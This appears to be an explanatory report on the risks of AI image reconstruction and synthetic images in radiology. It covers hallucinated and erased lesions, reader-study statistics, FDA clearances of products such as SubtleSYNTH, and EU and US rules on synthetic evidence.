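Here $p_{SS}$ is how often two different readers agree when both use standard images, and $p_{SN}$ is how often they agree when one uses standard images and the other uses new ones. If these are 80% and 78%, the loss is 2 points. The images count as interchangeable if the upper end of the confidence interval for $\gamma$ lies below a limit set in advance. This design doesn't require clinical ground truth, so it is practical when few patients have a biopsy, but it can't detect an error that both readers make.

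### Accelerated MRI

Knee MRI is a common test case for accelerated scanning. In *Highly accelerated knee magnetic resonance imaging using deep neural network (DNN)–based reconstruction*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) scanned 45 people both conventionally and with an accelerated method, dividing them between three scanners. Three specialists independently assessed the images and their diagnostic performance. Because the researchers ran the faster scan, the test included whatever noise and movement it brings, which a simulation made by discarding data from a slow scan might leave out. The drawback is that patients can move between the two scans.

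The choice of reference matters as much as the pairing. If researchers treat the conventional scan as the truth, a lesion that only the new scan shows counts as a false alarm, even if it is real. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective study assessing the validity of accelerated 2D Fast Spin Echo*, studied the detection of damaged knee cartilage, where a surgeon can check whether a lesion is real by looking into the joint with a camera. But as with biopsies, only patients who seem to need the procedure get it.

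Readers could recognize the false structures in the fastMRI challenge and the Deep Resolve Boost study because they had other images for comparison. Erased lesions are harder to find because they leave nothing in the accelerated image to make a reader suspicious.

### Synthetic contrast

Injecting a contrast agent containing gadolinium makes many tumours brighter and easier to see on MRI. The injection takes time and staff, and is unsuitable for some patients, including pregnant women and people with kidney failure. Researchers would like to predict the enhanced image from a scan taken with a smaller dose or none.

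The less contrast agent the patient receives, the more of the image the model has to infer. *Diffusion probabilistic versus generative adversarial models to reduce contrast agent dose* tested a GAN and a diffusion model on breast MRI with 5%, 10% and 25% of the normal dose. Two readers examined 50 scans without lesions and looked for bright spots that weren't in the original. Both readers found false lesions with both models at every dose, and more at 5% than at 25%. The false-positive rate did not differ significantly between the models, which is consistent with the null-space argument. In one patient, both models produced a false lesion at the 5% dose but not at the two higher doses.

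*Synthetic Post-Contrast Imaging through Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 review, includes both strong and weak results. One group used a network to simulate a quadruple dose of contrast from full-dose scans. Sensitivity for lesions rose by 16%, with a similar rate of false detections. Another group used nearly 2,000 scans to predict, without any contrast, which multiple sclerosis lesions would light up if it were given, but accuracy was only 70% to 75%. The studies covered different diseases and used different measures, so comparing them doesn't show precisely how much contrast helps, but strengthening the effect of contrast already in a scan is clearly easier than predicting that effect without any.

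### The 2026 breast MRI study

In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026) tried the hardest version of the task, predicting enhanced breast MRI from a scan taken before any injection. Their model works in a latent space and predicts the image at any time after the injection. Four breast radiologists from three centres tested it on 40 patients, split equally between large and small tumours, regular and irregular tumours, and early and late enhancement.

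The readers first described each tumour from a single image, without knowing whether it was real or synthetic. The table shows how well their descriptions agreed beyond chance (κ).

| Feature | Same reader, real and synthetic image | Different readers, real images |
|---|---|---|
| Type of lesion | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Shape | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Margins | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Enhancement pattern | 0.43 | 0.12 |

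Joshi and colleagues conclude that a synthetic image introduces less disagreement than already exists between radiologists. The comparison is unfair because the first column shows how often readers agree with themselves, and the second shows how often they agree with each other. One radiologist might call every doubtful margin "irregular" while another calls it "indeterminate". If the real margins were all doubtful, and the synthetic images blurred theirs until they were doubtful too, each reader would agree perfectly with themselves and never with the other. The high self-agreement would reflect the readers' habits, not the quality of the images. A test of interchangeability would compare one reader's description of the real image with another reader's description of the synthetic one.

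The readers next saw the real and synthetic images side by side and judged whether relying on the synthetic one would change the patient's care. They expected a major change to diagnosis or management in 48 of 160 judgments (30.0%), a minor change in 55 and none in 57. In the abstract, the researchers present this as support for the same decisions in 70% of cases. A major change in nearly a third of judgments is a serious failure rate for a tool meant to replace an injection, and the researchers say that real contrast remains indispensable for planning surgery.

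All four readers reported a major change for 4 of the 40 patients. In three of these, the synthetic image was visibly poor, so a radiologist might have known not to trust it. In the fourth, case 31, the synthetic image looked as good as the real scan, and readers described the tumour identically in both. But the synthetic image showed the tumour in the wrong place and with the wrong extent, which could lead to a biopsy or surgery on healthy tissue. The table of agreement couldn't show this error, because the features it covered (type, shape, margins and enhancement pattern) can all be correct for a tumour in the wrong place.

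In this study, images that looked more synthetic were more likely to change care, even after the team adjusted for case difficulty. The same readers judged both things at once, so thinking an image looked synthetic may have made them more likely to say it would change care. Even if the link is real, case 31 shows that an image can look natural and still change care.

The researchers also gave readers a map of the model's uncertainty, made by running the model 10 times with different random noise and marking where the results differed. When the map lowered readers' confidence, they asked for a real injection 88% of the time. However, readers noticed cases where the map showed low uncertainty but the image was wrong. As in the two-pixel example, repeated runs can all make the same mistake if the training data strongly favours one answer. With the synthetic image and map, readers said they would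 avoid or postpone the injection in 64% of cases, so an error that the map doesn't flag could well go unchecked.

Every patient in the reader study had a tumour, so the study couldn't measure how often the model adds one to an image of a healthy breast, which would matter most in screening.

### Why rare errors need large studies

Average agreement can be high even when readers miss disease at a dangerous rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and readers using a new kind of image agree with the correct diagnosis for all 900 healthy patients and 95 of those with cancer. Overall agreement is 99.5% and κ is 0.97, which most researchers would call nearly perfect. Yet the new images led readers to miss 1 cancer in 20. Overall agreement is high because most patients are healthy, so researchers need to report missed and added lesions separately.

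They also need enough patients to find errors that are rare. If a model erases a lesion with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no erased lesions in $n$ independent patients with lesions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If readers miss no lesions in 100 patients who have them, the upper bound on the miss rate is 2.95%. Even if all 45 people in Lee's knee study had a lesion and readers missed none, the bound would be 6.4%. To rule out a miss rate above 0.1%, researchers need about 3,000 patients with lesions and no misses. Any miss increases the number required.

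| Missed lesions found | Patients needed for a 1% bound | Patients needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

Adding readers doesn't reduce these numbers much. If a model erases a tumour, all four readers of that image will miss it, so 160 readings of 40 patients are closer to 40 independent tests than to 160. In the breast study, one convincing but misplaced tumour among 40 patients gives a rate of 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 13%, so the error could affect anywhere from one patient in a thousand to one in eight.

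Only patients with lesions count towards a bound on missed lesions. If 1% of people at a screening clinic have cancer, finding 3,000 cancers means scanning about 300,000 people. A bound on added lesions needs similar numbers of healthy patients, who are easier to find. A full paired study would also take a lot of radiologists' time. If three radiologists each read two versions of 3,000 scans, the 18,000 readings would take 1,500 hours at five minutes each.

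Archived scans with known diagnoses make these studies easier to run. Researchers can remove part of the data from thousands of complete scans, have the model fill it in, and use software to find the scans where the model's version differs most from the original. Radiologists then examine those pairs, along with a random sample of the rest, because the software will overlook some errors. Researchers can also fill the test set with the small, faint lesions that a model is most likely to lose. The miss rate in such a set will be higher than in ordinary patients, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how many errors to expect overall, but can use the results to identify which patients still need the full scan or the injection.

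## Evidence from products in clinical use and the rules that govern them

Hospitals already use image-to-image models on patients, even though the studies behind these products are far too small to rule out rare errors. Most of these products reduce noise in MRI, CT and PET scans or let hospitals scan faster. A smaller group makes synthetic CTs for radiotherapy planning, the task that the SynthRAD challenges tested.

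### Products on the market

AIRS Medical, the winner of the 2020 fastMRI challenge, sells MRI software called SwiftMR. According to AuntMinnie's *AIRS Medical's SwiftMR cleared to work alongside OEM AI tools*, the company says more than 1,700 hospitals and imaging centres in over 40 countries use it. The FDA has cleared SwiftMR to run on top of the deep-learning software that scanner makers build into their machines. In the company's example, adding it to a GE scanner with such software cut a routine brain exam from 15 minutes to 9. SwiftMR then processes the output of another network, so if the first network adds a false structure, the second receives it as part of the scan and may make it clearer.

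Subtle Medical, a Californian company, says its MRI and PET software is on more than 1,300 scanners, according to AuntMinnie's *Subtle Medical wins FDA clearance for CT image enhancement software*.

The risk of hallucination depends partly on how a company trained its network. A network trained only to minimize error will mostly blur or erase a rare lesion, as in the two-pixel example, while a generative model that samples can also add a false one. But an unstable network can add false structures whatever its training objective.

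Most of these products are probably in the error-minimizing group, but their public records aren't enough to confirm this. The FDA summaries for three of Subtle's products describe convolutional networks and don't mention GANs or diffusion models. However, "convolutional" describes a network's architecture, and the summaries don't give the training loss. A U-Net trained with a discriminator would be the generator of a GAN, and it could also be described as convolutional.

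Synthetic CT products vary more. *MRCAT brain*, an FDA record republished by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a Philips product whose network only outlines the bone and the body. The software then assigns CT values based on how much fat and water the MRI shows. It can put bone in the wrong place, but it doesn't draw new anatomy freely. ARTAssistant instead uses a deep-learning model to make a CT from an MRI or a cone-beam CT. Innolitics lists 560 training image sets from China and 247 test sets from the United States. Explicitly generative versions exist in research, such as the conditional GAN that Glide-Hurst and colleagues (2024) developed for low-field brain MRI.

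The label "generative AI" can also be misleading. Cognita CXR interprets chest X-rays and doesn't produce images, but its maker told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that it is the first generative model with the FDA's breakthrough designation. The designation speeds up review but doesn't authorize sale.

| Product | What it produces | Method | Test material in the FDA record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubtleSYNTH | An extra type of spine MRI | Convolutional network | 80 scans for measurements, 104 for readers |
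| SubtleHD | Cleaner, sharper MRI | Convolutional network, then ordinary filters | Sets of 97 and 471 samples |
| SubtleHD-PET | PET with less noise | Two convolutional networks | 203 and 122 scans |
| SubtleHD-CT | CT with less noise | Convolutional network | Test objects, and 270 scans for readers |
| AiMIFY | Brain MRI with stronger contrast | U-Net type network | 95 scans |
| ARTAssistant | Synthetic CT | Deep-learning model | 247 image sets |

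AiMIFY addresses an easier version of the synthetic-contrast problem. According to Innolitics, its intended use is to enhance scans taken with the standard dose of contrast agent, so the clearance doesn't cover reducing the dose or replacing the injection.

### How SubtleSYNTH won clearance

Of the products in the table, SubtleSYNTH comes closest to inventing a scan. It uses T1- and T2-weighted scans of the spine to make a STIR image, a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fat so that fluid and swelling stand out. A hospital that uses it can skip the real STIR scan. The T1 and T2 scans contain much of the necessary information, because fat is usually bright on both, while fluid is dark on T1 and bright on T2. A small area that mixes fat and fluid is harder to judge.

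The FDA cleared SubtleSYNTH on 11 July 2024, two months after receiving the application (FDA, 2024). The company used the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The predicate was SyMRI, which produces several types of brain image from one scan designed for that purpose. SubtleSYNTH covers a different part of the body and works from ordinary scans. The company argued that these differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. Given the null-space argument, however, they seem to raise a new question about whether ordinary scans contain enough information to determine the missing image.

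In the first test, the company compared 80 synthetic STIR images with real ones. It measured brightness in small regions of bone, disc, spinal fluid, spinal cord and fat, and found no significant bias. This test checks that ordinary tissue has about the right brightness, but a model could pass it even if it erased a small lesion outside the measured regions.

Two reader studies of the same 104 patients, each with at least four readers, tested whether synthetic STIR images were interchangeable with real ones. Every reader saw half of the patients with a real STIR image and half with a synthetic one, then saw the opposite versions at least a month later. They sorted the patients into eight categories, such as infection, trauma and normal. In Study A they saw only the STIR image, and in Study B they also had the patient's other scans.

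The synthetic images changed the level of agreement by an estimated 2.1 percentage points in Study A (95% interval −1.3 to 5.9) and 0.6 points in Study B (−4.2 to 5.9). The company had set a limit of 10 points. Its summary defines success as a figure "not significantly greater than 10%", a standard so weak that a tiny study with an interval from −10 to 30 would meet it, because the interval includes 10. The two main results also meet the stricter standard that the whole interval must lie below 10. The summary also reports success for every disease category and scanner maker, but it gives no intervals for them, and most categories had only 12 patients.

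Even if all 12 infections had remained visible on the synthetic images, the upper bound on the share of infections the model erases would be 22%. The categories could also hide errors, because a reader would still choose "trauma" if a patient had two fractures and the model erased one.

The scans came from California and New York, but the summary doesn't give the number of hospitals. A radiologist at the company assigned the reference categories, and the summary mentions no check against pathology or follow-up. The patients' ethnicity was unknown, so the company cited census figures for the two states, which describe all residents rather than the people who had spine scans. The test included some domain shift. Six patients had scans from 0.3-tesla machines, weaker than any in the training data, and some scans came from Toshiba machines, which were not represented in training. These numbers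 are too small to show how often the model fails on such scanners.

### What the 2026 clearances add

The FDA cleared Subtle's PET software in May 2026, and this software was tested more directly for hallucination. According to the FDA (2026) record, nuclear medicine physicians counted lesions in the standard and enhanced versions of 203 scans for one network and 122 for the other, and the company reports no false positives or false negatives. By the rule for rare errors, finding none in 203 patients is still consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%, and finding none in 122 is consistent with a rate of up to 2.4%. These bounds are optimistic for erased lesions because they assume that every patient had a lesion. The physicians also saw the two versions side by side, so the standard image could have influenced how they read the enhanced one.

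Counting lesions is a weak check if readers don't match them one by one. If the software erases one of a patient's three lesions and adds another elsewhere, the count is still three. The summary doesn't say whether the readers compared positions.

The network that uses both PET and CT raised PSNR by 1.2 decibels on average, but SSIM changes ranged from −0.064 to +0.057, so some images became less like the reference. With one tracer for prostate cancer, the software lowered the peak uptake in lesions, which doctors use to follow treatment, by an average of 6.7%. If a tumour measured 10 on a standard scan before treatment and didn't change, it would measure about 9.3 on a later enhanced scan, which could look like a slight response.

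The CT product's evidence relies on phantoms, objects of known composition that stand in for a patient. The FDA (2026) summary reports that the software made simulated round lesions, most of them 3 to 10 mm wide, easier to detect. Phantoms provide certain ground truth, which is rare in this field. But tests with round lesions on a plain background can't show whether a network would smooth away an irregular nodule beside a blood vessel.

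Radiologists then rated 270 pairs of patient scans. The company concludes that the software introduces no artefacts that affect diagnosis "in any image", but it applied the passing mark to the average score rather than to each image. The average would pass easily even if 5 of 100 images had the worst score, provided the other 95 had a perfect one. The PET study also applied its passing mark to an average.

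The company warns that performance is unknown on CTs that another deep-learning method has already reconstructed, and it instructs radiologists to use the enhanced image alongside the original. For PET, it advises caution with one reconstruction method. PET image quality also differed between hospitals that had supplied training data and those that hadn't, though the difference was no longer significant after the company balanced the two groups for anatomy and tracer.

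### Evidence after clearance

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search could have missed trials registered under another name, but even if it missed nine of every ten outcome studies, about 98% of the devices would have none. It covers all medical AI and doesn't give a separate figure for image enhancement. It may also be unreasonable to expect an outcome trial for a noise filter.

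Prospective studies of accelerated MRI, such as the knee studies by Lee's and Wu's teams, have tested diagnosis rather than patients' outcomes. The Deep Resolve Boost study is closer to an incident report, because other MRI sequences showed that apparent signs of disease in two patients were artefacts. In Joshi's study, the researchers found the misplaced breast tumour because they had the real contrast scan. Well-documented cases like these come from settings where someone could compare the model's output with another image.

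### Why a vanished lesion rarely comes to light

In routine use, hospitals usually don't acquire the scan that would reveal the software's mistakes. A hospital buys SubtleSYNTH to avoid acquiring a real STIR image, and a patient who has an accelerated MRI doesn't also have the slow one. Denoising software keeps the original image, so a radiologist can check it. But if the hospital shortened the scan because it planned to denoise the image, the original may be too noisy to show whether a faint spot was real.

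False additions are somewhat easier to discover, because they can lead to a biopsy or another scan that finds nothing. An erased lesion leads to no further tests. If the tumour appears on a scan a year later, the doctors will probably assume that it is new, that it was too small to see before, or that the first radiologist overlooked it.

Doctors can report an incident only if someone connects a missed lesion with the software. Suppose a product erases 1,000 lesions, later scans reveal 200 of them, and in 20 of those cases a doctor checks the original data. If half of those doctors report what they find, the authorities receive 10 reports for 1,000 errors. These numbers are invented, but they show why a short list of incidents is poor evidence that a product is safe. Hospitals could learn more by also giving a small random sample of patients the conventional scan and pooling the results.

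### What US and EU law require

The FDA places all four Subtle products in the table in class II, its middle risk category. After clearance, a manufacturer must maintain a quality system, which since February 2026 has followed the international standard ISO 13485. It must also file a report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths and serious injuries. A missed cancer could be reportable, but only if someone suspects that the software contributed to the miss.

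Manufacturers normally need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety, unless the FDA has already approved a change-control plan that covers it. The plan for SubtleHD-PET covers new strengths of denoising and additional training data. Such updates could help with unfamiliar scanners, but they also mean that a hospital may later use a different network from the one in the original reader study.

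The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, doesn't depend on a predicate in the same way. Manufacturers must produce a clinical evaluation, which can draw on data about an equivalent device, and keep collecting clinical data after the product goes on sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent organization called a notified body has to assess it. Manufacturers must report most serious incidents within 15 days.

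The EU's AI Act adds requirements for such devices on data quality, documentation and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies them to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these requirements wouldn't apply directly. Privacy law applies separately to the patient data used to develop a model.

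Neither the EU nor the US has a special approval route for synthetic images as evidence, so the manufacturer has to justify why the images are suitable for the particular claim. The EU's AI Act requires test data to represent the people a system is meant for, which is hard to demonstrate with synthetic patients alone. The FDA's 2023 guidance on simulation evidence covers models built on physics or known mechanisms, but not standalone machine-learning models.

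Simulated data is already used in evidence for medical devices. The phantoms in the SubtleHD-CT application included a digital one from FDA scientists. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes M-SYNTH, a set of 45,000 simulated mammograms for comparing AI tools. The FDA warns in its entry for T-SYNTH, a related set of 3D breast images, that the set cannot fully replace real patient data. The FDA scientists who developed ScoreCard likewise write that their measurements can inform expert judgment but not replace it.

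### Making generated images acceptable as evidence

Yulia Gel of Virginia Tech and colleagues at three other universities developed a statistical tool to determine whether synthetic images could replace patients' images in a device trial. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in November 2026. Gel wants such trials to "reach the same conclusions we would get with real people", according to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026). The team tested the tool by comparing synthetic mammograms with real ones in an evaluation that involved different radiation doses. The FDA helped fund the work and is discussing a customized version with the team, but it hasn't adopted the tool as a standard.

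The tool combines statistics with computational topology, the study of how shapes connect. A common topological method gradually lowers a brightness threshold and records where bright spots appear and merge. In a row of pixels with values 1, 9, 3, 7 and 1, the first spot appears at 9 and the second at 7, and they merge at 3, so the second spot persists for 4 grey levels. If a generator's blurring raises the pixel between them from 3 to 6, the second spot persists for only 1 level. Comparing images this way can detect structural damage that barely changes their average brightness.

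Virginia Tech's announcement gives no guaranteed error rate for the tool. An ordinary test for a difference can limit how often it rejects a good synthetic data set, for example to 5%, but as in reader studies, finding no significant difference doesn't prove equivalence. To support a trial without patients, researchers would need to show that the trial's result, such as the sensitivity of a new scanner, stays within a set margin of the result with patients.

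If researchers test 100,000 points in a brain scan separately at the 5% level, they should expect about 5,000 false differences even between two equivalent sets of scans. William & Mary's *Making medical images make sense* (2025) describes how researchers avoided this problem by using confidence regions that cover the whole brain at once. They used these regions to compare real functional MRI scans of people tapping their fingers with scans generated by a diffusion model trained on such data.

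SYNTHIA, a European project, aims to use synthetic data more broadly in medical research. Its lung cancer programme, led by a Spanish research institute and GE Healthcare, plans to generate lung nodules and to turn low-dose CTs into normal-dose ones. SYNTHIA also aims to produce synthetic external control arms. In a trial with such an arm, researchers give every real participant the new treatment and compare them with generated patients representing usual care. These goals aren't yet evidence that the approach works.

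A synthetic control arm could make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a generator was trained on older records in which 50% of patients survived for a year, but better general care has since raised this to 60%. If 60% of patients on the new drug survive, the drug will appear to have raised survival by 10 points, even though it had no effect. Generating more patients doesn't correct this error, and it can make the result look more precise than it is. With records from 200 patients, the standard error of a 50% survival rate is about 3.5 points. A researcher who generates 10,000 patients and treats them as real will calculate a standard error of 0.5 points, although the information still comes from 200 people.

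### Faster trials and models that test other models

The case for synthetic trials is strongest when a conventional trial would be slow, costly or harmful. A simulator can produce mammograms of the same virtual patient at ten different doses, a comparison that would expose a real woman to unnecessary radiation. It can also put the same tumour in the same place for two machines, so any difference in the results comes from the machines. Sizikova, Badal and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging*, distinguish physical simulators, which model both the patient and the scanner, from generative models, which learn from existing images. This difference is crucial for a new scanner, because a generative model trained on the old machine's images has no information about what the new one will record, while a simulator can calculate it if the physics is right.

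The main danger of testing one learned model with another is that both may fail on the same cases. Suppose that 20% of real lung nodules are faint and a denoiser erases half of them, so it loses 10% of all nodules. If only 2% of the nodules in a generator's images are faint, a trial on those images will show a loss of 1%. The denoiser will appear ten times safer than it is because the generator produced too few of the difficult cases. A larger trial would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

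Some products have already been tested on another model's output. Innolitics lists 247 synthetic CTs in the evaluation of AccuContour 4.0, which outlines organs for radiotherapy, and lists no clinical trial. Testing the software on synthetic CTs is sensible because clinics may use it on them, but a high Dice score shows only that it can outline the organs in the synthetic image. If the model that generated the image moved the edge of the bladder by 5 mm, AccuContour could trace that edge perfectly and still put the outline in the wrong place in the patient.

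A manufacturer could reduce this risk by scanning a smaller group of real patients on the new machine and checking whether the synthetic trial had predicted the results. It would have to record the predictions beforehand and include difficult cases, such as faint nodules. If the predictions were accurate, the manufacturer could then use synthetic images to test doses and settings it hadn't used on the patients, though a disease missing from both the real and synthetic images would remain untested.
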